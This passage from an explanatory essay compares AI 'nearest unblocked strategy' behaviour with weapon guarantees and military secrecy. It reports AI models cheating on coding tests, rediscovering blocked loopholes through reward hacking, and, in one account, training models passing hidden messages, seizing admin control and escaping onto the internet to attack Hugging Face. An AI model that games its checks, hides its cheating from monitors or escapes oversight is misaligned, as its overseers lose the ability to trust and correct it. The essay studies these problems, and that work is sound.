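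Qwen's second patch worked because it covered something the known routes had in common, which is roughly what Armstrong hoped an AI could infer for itself. Here people made the inference and software enforced it. The patch may still leave a gap, since a copy of the project on another site would have a different address. Rogero reports that agents elsewhere have looked for such copies.

### The two problems side by side

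| | An AI with forbidden options | A weapon with a verified envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the optimising | The AI | The opponent |
| Whose goal it serves | The designers' goal, as they managed to specify it | The opponent's own goal |
| What lies inside the boundary | Options that the designers forbid | Attacks that the guarantee covers |
| Who must know the boundary | Nobody has to tell the AI, because forbidden options simply score badly | The opponent, who learns it from documents, observation or probing |
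| What a repair does | Removes more options | Covers more attacks, which may make the cheapest successful one more expensive |

Both are problems of constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option that satisfies some condition. That option often lies at the edge of what the condition allows. The AI looks for the highest-scoring option that the ban leaves open, so if scores rise towards the forbidden region, it ends up right beside that region. The opponent looks for the cheapest attack that works. If an attack works with craft to spare, the opponent can send fewer, until it reaches the smallest wave that gets through.

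However, an option that barely escapes a ban can be almost as good for the AI as the forbidden one, while an attack that barely leaves the verified envelope may achieve nothing, like five craft sent against the faster harbour gun. The easiest attack that works lies further out, at the failure boundary. The margin between the envelope and that boundary protects the harbour, and a narrowly worded ban has no such margin. A designer can add one by forbidding more than the known harm, as Qwen did, at the risk of blocking useful work.

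### Changing what the searcher wants

An AI's designers can try to change its goal through training or instructions, like the stricter prompt in *ImpossibleBench*. They can also offer it an acceptable alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger software projects fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

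A defender can't retrain the enemy. It can negotiate, or move the ship to make an attack less rewarding, but the enemy will still want to sink the ship. That leaves the defender blocking bad options one after another while the enemy searches for others, an approach that Yudkowsky and Christiano both distrusted for AI.

Designers can often see what the AI is about to do as well. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers read each plan before the AI acts on it, and METR found that o3 described its cheating openly in its code. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly. An opponent has a reason from the start to hide the next attack.

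### Lists of approved actions and lists of assumptions

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from approved strategies, rather than from every conceivable strategy outside a set of forbidden categories. A list of approved strategies can confine the AI if software prevents it from doing anything else, but the list may omit useful actions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models entirely, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on honest tasks also got worse.

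A weapon's assumptions don't restrict the opponent the way an approved list restricts an AI, because the opponent never agreed to them and no software enforces them. An AI can do more when an item is added to its approved list, but adding an assumption only weakens the guarantee, without changing what the opponent can do.

The defender can use an approved list for the weapon by allowing it to fire only in verified conditions, but an opponent could then stop it from firing by creating unverified ones. The defender can also make some assumptions true by physical means. For example, an intact net across the harbour mouth confines boats whether or not their crews know about the guarantee, though somebody could cut it.

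### What each move costs

A repair can succeed without closing every gap because each attack costs the opponent money. Suppose each craft costs $1 million and the opponent would pay up to $6 million to sink the ship. Beating the gun that fails at five craft costs $5 million, so the attack is worth making. Beating the one that fails at seven costs $7 million, so the opponent has no reason to attack even if it knows exactly where that gun fails. The protection lasts until craft become cheaper or the ship becomes more valuable.

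An AI in training can try another option with almost no effort. Designers can penalise bad outcomes, but a strategy that avoids those outcomes escapes the penalties. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied this in simulations of real regulations, such as airline ticket rules and drug patents. They removed amendments that had closed known loopholes and trained a model to score well under the original rules. The model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61 per cent of the amendments without being told to look for them. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the total number of discoveries.

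In the harbour, every attack uses up craft, whichever route the attacker takes. A penalty in the simulations discouraged only the route it applied to. An opponent with a captured copy of the weapon's software is closer to the AI's position, because it can test attacks on the copy and use up craft only in the final one.

### Nearby variants or larger jumps

The same mathematics can make a blocked agent move a little or a long way, although the term "nearest unblocked strategy" suggests only a small move. In a simple example, options lie on a line from 0 to 10. The best option, at 3, scores 10, and a separate option at 8 scores 7. Scores around each fall by 2 for every unit of distance. If designers forbid everything within 1 unit of the best option, the agent can still score almost 8 just outside the ban, so it picks a close variant. If they forbid everything within 2 units, the best score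 at the edge is just under 6, so the agent jumps to the separate option.

So a narrow patch tends to produce a close variant, and a broad one makes a jump to a different strategy more likely. The earlier evidence roughly fits this. In Go, after KataGo was trained on known rings, an adversary used a slightly different ring, but the rule against early passing led to the unrelated ring attack. Over Ukraine, flying the same drones higher was a small change, and building jet-powered ones was a larger one that needed new production.

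Liu and colleagues also found close variants of blocked loopholes. Their software added a written rule against each successful loophole and then continued training. In five settings they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Later ones often used the same mechanism while complying with the wording of the new rules. Many of those rules covered only the visible result of a loophole, so different rules might have produced fewer variants.

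Rogero describes an incident at OpenAI in 2026 that included both kinds of move. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software management system. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed in early July, when the system crashed. The company revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to pass messages through the same system. Shortly afterwards, they broke out onto the internet and began coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their tasks.

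What counts as nearby depends on how one measures distance. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist whose program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage in the rear as fuel ships. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. From 1982, the organisers slowed this exchange. Lenat wrote that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, including a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile. Both tricks dealt with damaged ships, but a rule about trading places would not have covered a ship that fires on itself.

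Sometimes a blocked agent finds nothing that works. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, reports that agents submitted work that tried to bypass the checks in 132 of 1,300 runs, and the checks caught all 132. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a coding model, the developers had a separate agent attack the training tasks before use. The agent found many workarounds that the developers had never seen, and they kept fixing the tasks until it could find no more.

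This kind of search works well for finding close variants, because the searching agent has the same tools as the model that will later face the task. A weapon's engineers can search in the same way using the craft and tactics they know an opponent has, but they are less likely to find an attack that depends on equipment the opponent hasn't built yet.

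## Whether keeping the assumptions secret protects the weapon or only buys time

A weapon's owner can slow an opponent's search for a way past the weapon by hiding the assumptions behind its guarantee, but can't stop the search. Cryptographers have held for more than a century that a defence should never depend on this kind of secrecy, while most armed forces hide whatever they can. Both positions have good evidence, but from different kinds of defence.

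### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The best known is that the system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without doing harm. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose and can replace, has to stay secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

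Many people handle a cipher machine, and an army may need years to replace one, but it can change a key overnight. According to a former official of the US National Security Agency, the agency routinely assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that the principle only requires designers to treat the method as public while they create it, not to publish it. For a weapon, this means engineers should work out how it would perform against an opponent who has read the test report. The owner may then keep the report secret.

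### The secret ciphers of TETRA

TETRA is a radio standard from 1995. Police forces, armed forces, and railway and power grid operators use it in more than 100 countries. ETSI, the European standards body behind it, published most of the specification but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, started work on the ciphers on 1 January 2021 and first contacted the Dutch authorities on 14 December. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels describe how they recovered the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and found five vulnerabilities. One cipher, TEA1, had an advertised key length of 80 bits, but a step in the software cut it to 32. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a laptop can find the right one in about a minute. At that speed, trying every 80-bit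 key would take some 535 million years. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that a laptop from 1998 needed 12.5 hours to find the shortened key, so the cipher was already weak in its early years.

The researchers also published two stronger ciphers, TEA2 and TEA3, and found no practical way to break either. Publication seems to have done the two ciphers little damage because their strength came from the length of the key, whereas TEA1 had hardly any protection apart from secrecy.

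Secrecy probably misled TETRA's users more than its enemies. Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably already had the specification, while the non-disclosure agreements kept many users uninformed. In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, called obscurity "also a way of maintaining security" and said he knew of no attacks. But he accepted that the true key strength wasn't publicly available. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence of attacks either, though someone who only intercepts and decrypts TEA1 traffic leaves no trace.

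Murgatroyd also argued that the flaws outside TEA1 had nothing to do with the secret ciphers. He was partly right. Meijer and colleagues say that anyone could have found one of the most severe flaws without seeing the ciphers, yet nobody had reported it in more than twenty years. They suspect that the secrecy discouraged researchers from studying TETRA. This is a guess, and the same facts also suggest that publishing a design achieves little unless someone competent examines it.

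In October 2023 Murgatroyd's committee agreed to publish all the ciphers, including replacements it had introduced in 2022 and at first kept secret. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used. ETSI had recommended that TEA1's users add another layer of encryption, which was also proprietary. The same researchers found flaws in that layer too, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025).

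### When hiding helps

If an opponent learns how fast a gun turns, the owner can't change that speed overnight, as they could a cipher key. TETRA's owners distributed their secret in millions of radios that anyone could buy, whereas a navy may own a few dozen harbour guns and keep them under guard.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who advised the Clinton administration on privacy, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder, but if that intruder survives or has friends watching, the next one walks around it. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attacks are rare, and when attackers learn little from each one and can't pass on what they learn.

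Attackers can easily try a computer firewall thousands of times. Swire contrasts this with a large air-defence system that has several linked control centres. An attacker can probe parts of it, but only a full-scale attack shows how the whole system responds, and nobody can rehearse one. Ukraine's air defences have had less of this protection, because Russia attacks them so often that each raid can serve as a rehearsal for the next. An opponent who has one chance to sink a ship has far less opportunity to learn about its defences by trial and error.

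Swire advises defenders to assume that a determined wartime enemy knows every flaw the defenders know about. He bases his case for secrecy on how seldom the enemy can test what it knows.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, which it can run as often as it likes. In an exchange preserved in Aitel (2004), *Security & Obscurity*, Swire replied that attackers sometimes lack continuous access, for example when the program runs on someone else's computer. Both points apply to weapons. A gun on a guarded pier is hard for an enemy to test repeatedly, but a cheap autonomous drone that crashes behind enemy lines may give the enemy a copy to test as often as it likes.

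Some parts of a defence also stay secret longer than others. Swire notes that an intruder who falls into a pit discovers it, but can walk past a hidden camera without learning anything. Firing a gun reveals its speed, but a system that quietly records suspected probing can work for years without revealing what it looks for, provided the owner doesn't react in ways that give it away.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, adds the benefits to the defender. Disclosure can teach defenders how to fix a flaw or warn others who have the same one, and he combines this with its help to attackers:

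| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Sharing among trusted defenders |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

Swire puts most military secrets in the top left. An armed force knows who its own people are and can order them to install a repair without telling the world. The harbour gun's turning speed fits there as long as no outsider could help improve it. A software fault in guns that several allies own belongs in the top right, because each ally needs the repair and the enemy would like to know about the fault. If the enemy has already found the fault, telling everyone does little harm, and the owner may gain from outside help.

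Some evidence from software security suggests that limiting disclosure mostly delays attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on software flaws that finders had announced to everyone with attacks on flaws they had reported through restricted channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. The effect was larger when many flaws became known at once, perhaps because attackers expected the defenders to be busy. The comparison covers commercial software, which anyone can attack repeatedly, so it probably understates how much secrecy protects a guarded weapon.

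### Capabilities that stop working once known

The best military argument for secrecy comes from *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, in which the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017) discuss "clandestine capabilities". Unlike a new tank, these may not work at all once the enemy knows of them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover some of the capability.

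That secret gave only temporary protection, but it was still useful. The broken wartime secrets were useful in the same way. British bombers benefited from Window for some months, even though Germany eventually adapted.

Secrecy also has a political drawback, because a defence can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more willing to show a capability when they could replace it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. Their earlier essay describes one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. An American programme called Canopy Wing, known from East German intelligence sources, was allegedly designed to disrupt Soviet command systems. The Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983 the United States revealed that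 it could intercept Soviet air-defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Other sources could partly replace those intercepts, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly.

An owner can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long say that the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked while feeding it false technical information. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that states show the capability and conceal the technical data.

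Whether the harbour gun's owner should keep its limit secret depends on how good the gun is. Suppose again that craft cost $1 million each and the opponent will spend up to $6 million. An owner whose gun fails at seven craft would like the opponent to know this, since the attack would cost too much, while an owner whose gun fails at five would rather keep quiet. But if owners of good guns usually advertise them, an opponent will take silence as a sign of weakness. The owner of the weaker gun could lie, so an opponent will want proof, and a convincing demonstration may reveal enough to help the opponent build a countermeasure.

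### Learning time and update time

Secrecy and updates work together, and a simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how. Suppose an opponent needs L months to find a weapon's limit, and the defender changes the limit every U months. After each change the opponent has to start again. The weapon is safe for the first L months of each cycle and exposed for the rest, so it is exposed for this fraction of the time:

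(U − L)/U, or never if L exceeds U

| Time the opponent needs to find the limit | Exposed, with a change every 12 months | Exposed, with a change every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 75% |
| 3 months | 75% | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% | Never |

Better secrecy might lengthen the opponent's search from three months to six. An owner who changes the limit every year would still be exposed half the time, while one who changes it every four months would never be exposed. Each month added to the search reduces the share of time the owner is exposed by about 8 percentage points with yearly changes and 25 points with changes every four months, until it reaches zero. If the owner never changes the limit, secrecy only delays the first attack.

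TETRA comes close to that last case. Midnight Blue needed less than a year, and ETSI introduced replacement ciphers about 27 years after the original standard. If a hostile state had started in 1995 and needed a year, the exposure under the model would be 26/27, or 96 per cent. Reverse-engineering tools were worse in 1995, so the search might well have taken longer, but it would have needed over 13 years to bring the exposure below half.

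The model leaves out several things that usually favour the opponent:

- **Uneven search times.** An opponent who needs three months on average may take one month in half the cycles and five in the other half. With a change every four months, the exposure is then 75 per cent in half the cycles and zero in the rest. The average is 37.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an opponent who always takes three.
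- **Old limits that remain usable.** If a fifth of the weapons never receive the change, they stay exposed all the time. Average exposure across the force in the 25 per cent case rises to 40 per cent. An opponent can also keep a method that stopped working and try it again after a later change.
- **The opponent's choice of moment.** One exposed month in four may be all an opponent needs, if it can wait for that month and has to succeed only once.
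- **Leaks.** A stolen document can cut the search to nothing until the next change.

One omitted factor favours the defender, because an opponent who knows a limit may still lack the means to exceed it, as Russia did until its factories could produce jet drones in large numbers. The time needed to reach that scale of production adds to L.

Verification also limits how short U can be. If engineers need six months to prove a new limit, an owner who changes it every four months is fielding weapons with no current guarantee. An owner can partly avoid this by proving several configurations in advance and rotating them. Something like this already exists on warships with Aegis, an American air-defence system. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior crew prepares the system's automatic behaviour before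 each deployment, in "packages" that the captain can activate. The packages are meant to suit the mission, but the same procedure could also confuse an enemy. A patient opponent would eventually learn every package, and would then only have to recognise which one was in use.

### A public outline with private numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must tell power companies what kind of attack to prepare for without revealing to attackers what would be enough to succeed. It requires the guards at a nuclear plant to protect against a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. This is an assumption about the opponent, like the harbour gun's four craft a minute. The company must show that the plant's defences hold against attacks within that threat, and government forces are mainly responsible for anything stronger.

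Federal regulations publicly outline the threat that nuclear plants must defend against, which includes a trained and armed group that may have help from an insider, vehicle bombs, and cyberattacks. The NRC shares the specifics, such as the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, only with people who need them and have passed the required checks. At least once every three years, a team playing the attackers tests each plant's guards. The public gets a summary of results across the industry but no account of weaknesses at particular plants.

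This arrangement gives guards, designers and inspectors an agreed threat to work from, and lets outsiders debate its general shape. The main criticisms concern how the NRC chose the assumptions. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the revision that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. NRC staff had drafted assumptions from intelligence about terrorists, invited comments from the nuclear industry and others, and then weakened some of the assumptions the industry had objected to. The auditors found that this process created the appearance of industry influence, though they didn't conclude that the industry had dictated the result. They also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

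A weapon's manufacturer has a similar incentive to assume a weak opponent, because performance against one is easier to guarantee and few people can object if the description is secret. The auditors could examine the NRC's choices because they had access to the withheld details, so an owner who keeps a weapon's assumptions secret needs an independent reviewer who is allowed to read them.

Other critics objected to what the public outline left out. When the NRC revised the rule in 2007, it excluded deliberate attacks by aircraft, reasoning that the military and the aviation authorities were responsible for preventing them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged this in court and lost in 2009. An attacker could also read about the omission, but if the NRC had kept the outline secret too, the public could not have questioned it. No American plant has faced an armed assault of the kind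 the NRC describes, so it is hard to say how much protection the withheld numbers add.

### What secrecy costs the owner's own side

The people who most need to know where a guarantee stops are usually on the side that uses the weapon. A harbour commander who has heard only that the gun "defends against small aircraft" may leave a ship in port when intelligence warns of eight aircraft. Another commander, who knows too little about the gun to trust it, may send away a ship it could have protected.

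Crews also need practice, and Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret tends to underperform because its users never try it in realistic conditions. Secrecy hampers planners too. The US military protects its most sensitive projects through "special access programs", which only named people may know about. Green and Long report that such capabilities sometimes appear in classified war games as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Players have to trust that the capability exists and works, without learning when it would fail. Very few people have access to all the secret programmes, and most of those who do are too senior and busy to plan how the programmes fit together.

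Allies are worse off because they may depend on a weapon they didn't test. TETRA's customers bought radios without knowing that other versions had stronger ciphers, and non-disclosure agreements made it hard for them to find out. An ally who buys the harbour gun without seeing the figure of 60 metres a second could place it on a coast where the local threat flies at 70.

Outside testers can't look for mistakes in a proof they aren't allowed to read. The same objection applies to the call to keep classifier certificates confidential. Restricted testing is a partial answer, and Murgatroyd told Zetter that he saw nothing wrong with independent reviews whose findings became public while the ciphers stayed secret. But such a review depends on the owner choosing the testers and acting on what they find. Swire argues that government agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret because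 they face no competitors who might expose a weak product.

Legal reviewers need the envelope too. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. To do this for a weapon that selects its own targets, a reviewer must know when it reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Cleared lawyers can review the weapon in private, and the protocol doesn't require states to publish the results. Paul Scharre says in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* (Harvard International Review) that many states reveal little about their reviews, or even about whether they have a review process. He suggests more openness about these procedures to build confidence between rivals. A state could describe how it tests and reviews its weapons without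 giving the envelope's numbers.

A weapon's limit is more likely to leak as more people learn it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 18 per cent if 200 people know and 86 per cent if 2,000 do. An owner who needs thousands of operators, allies and testers to understand a weapon should therefore expect the opponent to learn its limits before long, and needs a defence that will still work when that happens.

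### Defences that still work against an informed opponent

The faster harbour gun's margin still helps after an opponent learns what the gun is guaranteed to handle. Once the opponent also learns where the gun actually fails, the margin helps only if the opponent lacks the means to reach that point. If the opponent can launch at most six craft in a minute and the gun fails at seven, the owner could publish every test result. But the owner has to pay for capacity it hopes never to need, and the opponent can buy more craft.

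Overlapping defences require an informed opponent to meet several conditions at once. Suppose the harbour has the gun that fails when five craft attack and a jammer that stops any number of radio-controlled craft. Suppose also that radio-controlled craft cost $1 million each and self-steering craft cost $2 million each.

| Defence | Cheapest attack that works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gun alone | Five radio-controlled craft | $5 million |
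| Jammer alone | One self-steering craft | $2 million |
| Gun and jammer | Five self-steering craft | $10 million |

Even though the opponent knows everything in the table, beating the two defences together takes more resources than beating both separately, but only if they have different limits. Two guns that rely on the same radar may both fail when the radar does, and a second gun with the same speed limit as the first adds little against craft that exceed it.

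Feldman and colleagues similarly recommend that military AI models built for the same task differ from each other, and that engineers regularly modify or rebuild them, so that an enemy can't rely on what it learns from one captured system. Swire suggested shipping ordinary software in many slightly different versions for the same reason. Engineers then have to verify every version, and small differences may not be enough to stop an attack from working on other versions. The ring attack in Go worked against several separately developed programs once a human player understood it.

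Randomised defence comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a random schedule. The attacker learns the probabilities and picks the best target without knowing where the defence will be on a particular day. The method is public, and the day's random draw is kept secret, like the key to a cipher.

Suppose one mobile gun has to protect two harbours. Sinking the ship in harbour A is worth $6 million to the opponent and sinking the one in harbour B is worth $3 million. An attack always fails where the gun is and always succeeds where it isn't. If the gun stays at A, the opponent attacks B and gains $3 million. If the gun is at A with probability p, attacking A is worth 6(1 − p) on average and attacking B is worth 3p. The defender does best by making these equal:

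6(1 − p) = 3p, so p = 2/3

Either attack is then worth $2 million on average, so an opponent has no reason to make one that costs more than that. This holds even if the opponent knows that p is two thirds, whereas masking a limit becomes less effective once the opponent suspects it.

Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such games in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Coast Guard began using one in 2011 to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. A Coast Guard team that took the attacker's point of view judged the Boston patrols a better deterrent after the change. This was expert opinion, because there were no attacks to count before or after.

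Randomising where a verified gun stands is easier than randomising how it behaves. If the software picks a new firing rule each night, engineers have to prove the guarantee for every rule it might pick, and the crew has to know which one is in force. An attack that beats all the rules also beats any random mixture of them. The random choice also has to stay secret, because an opponent who learns each night where the mobile gun is will attack the other harbour and gain $4 million on average, which is worse for the defender than leaving the gun at A permanently.
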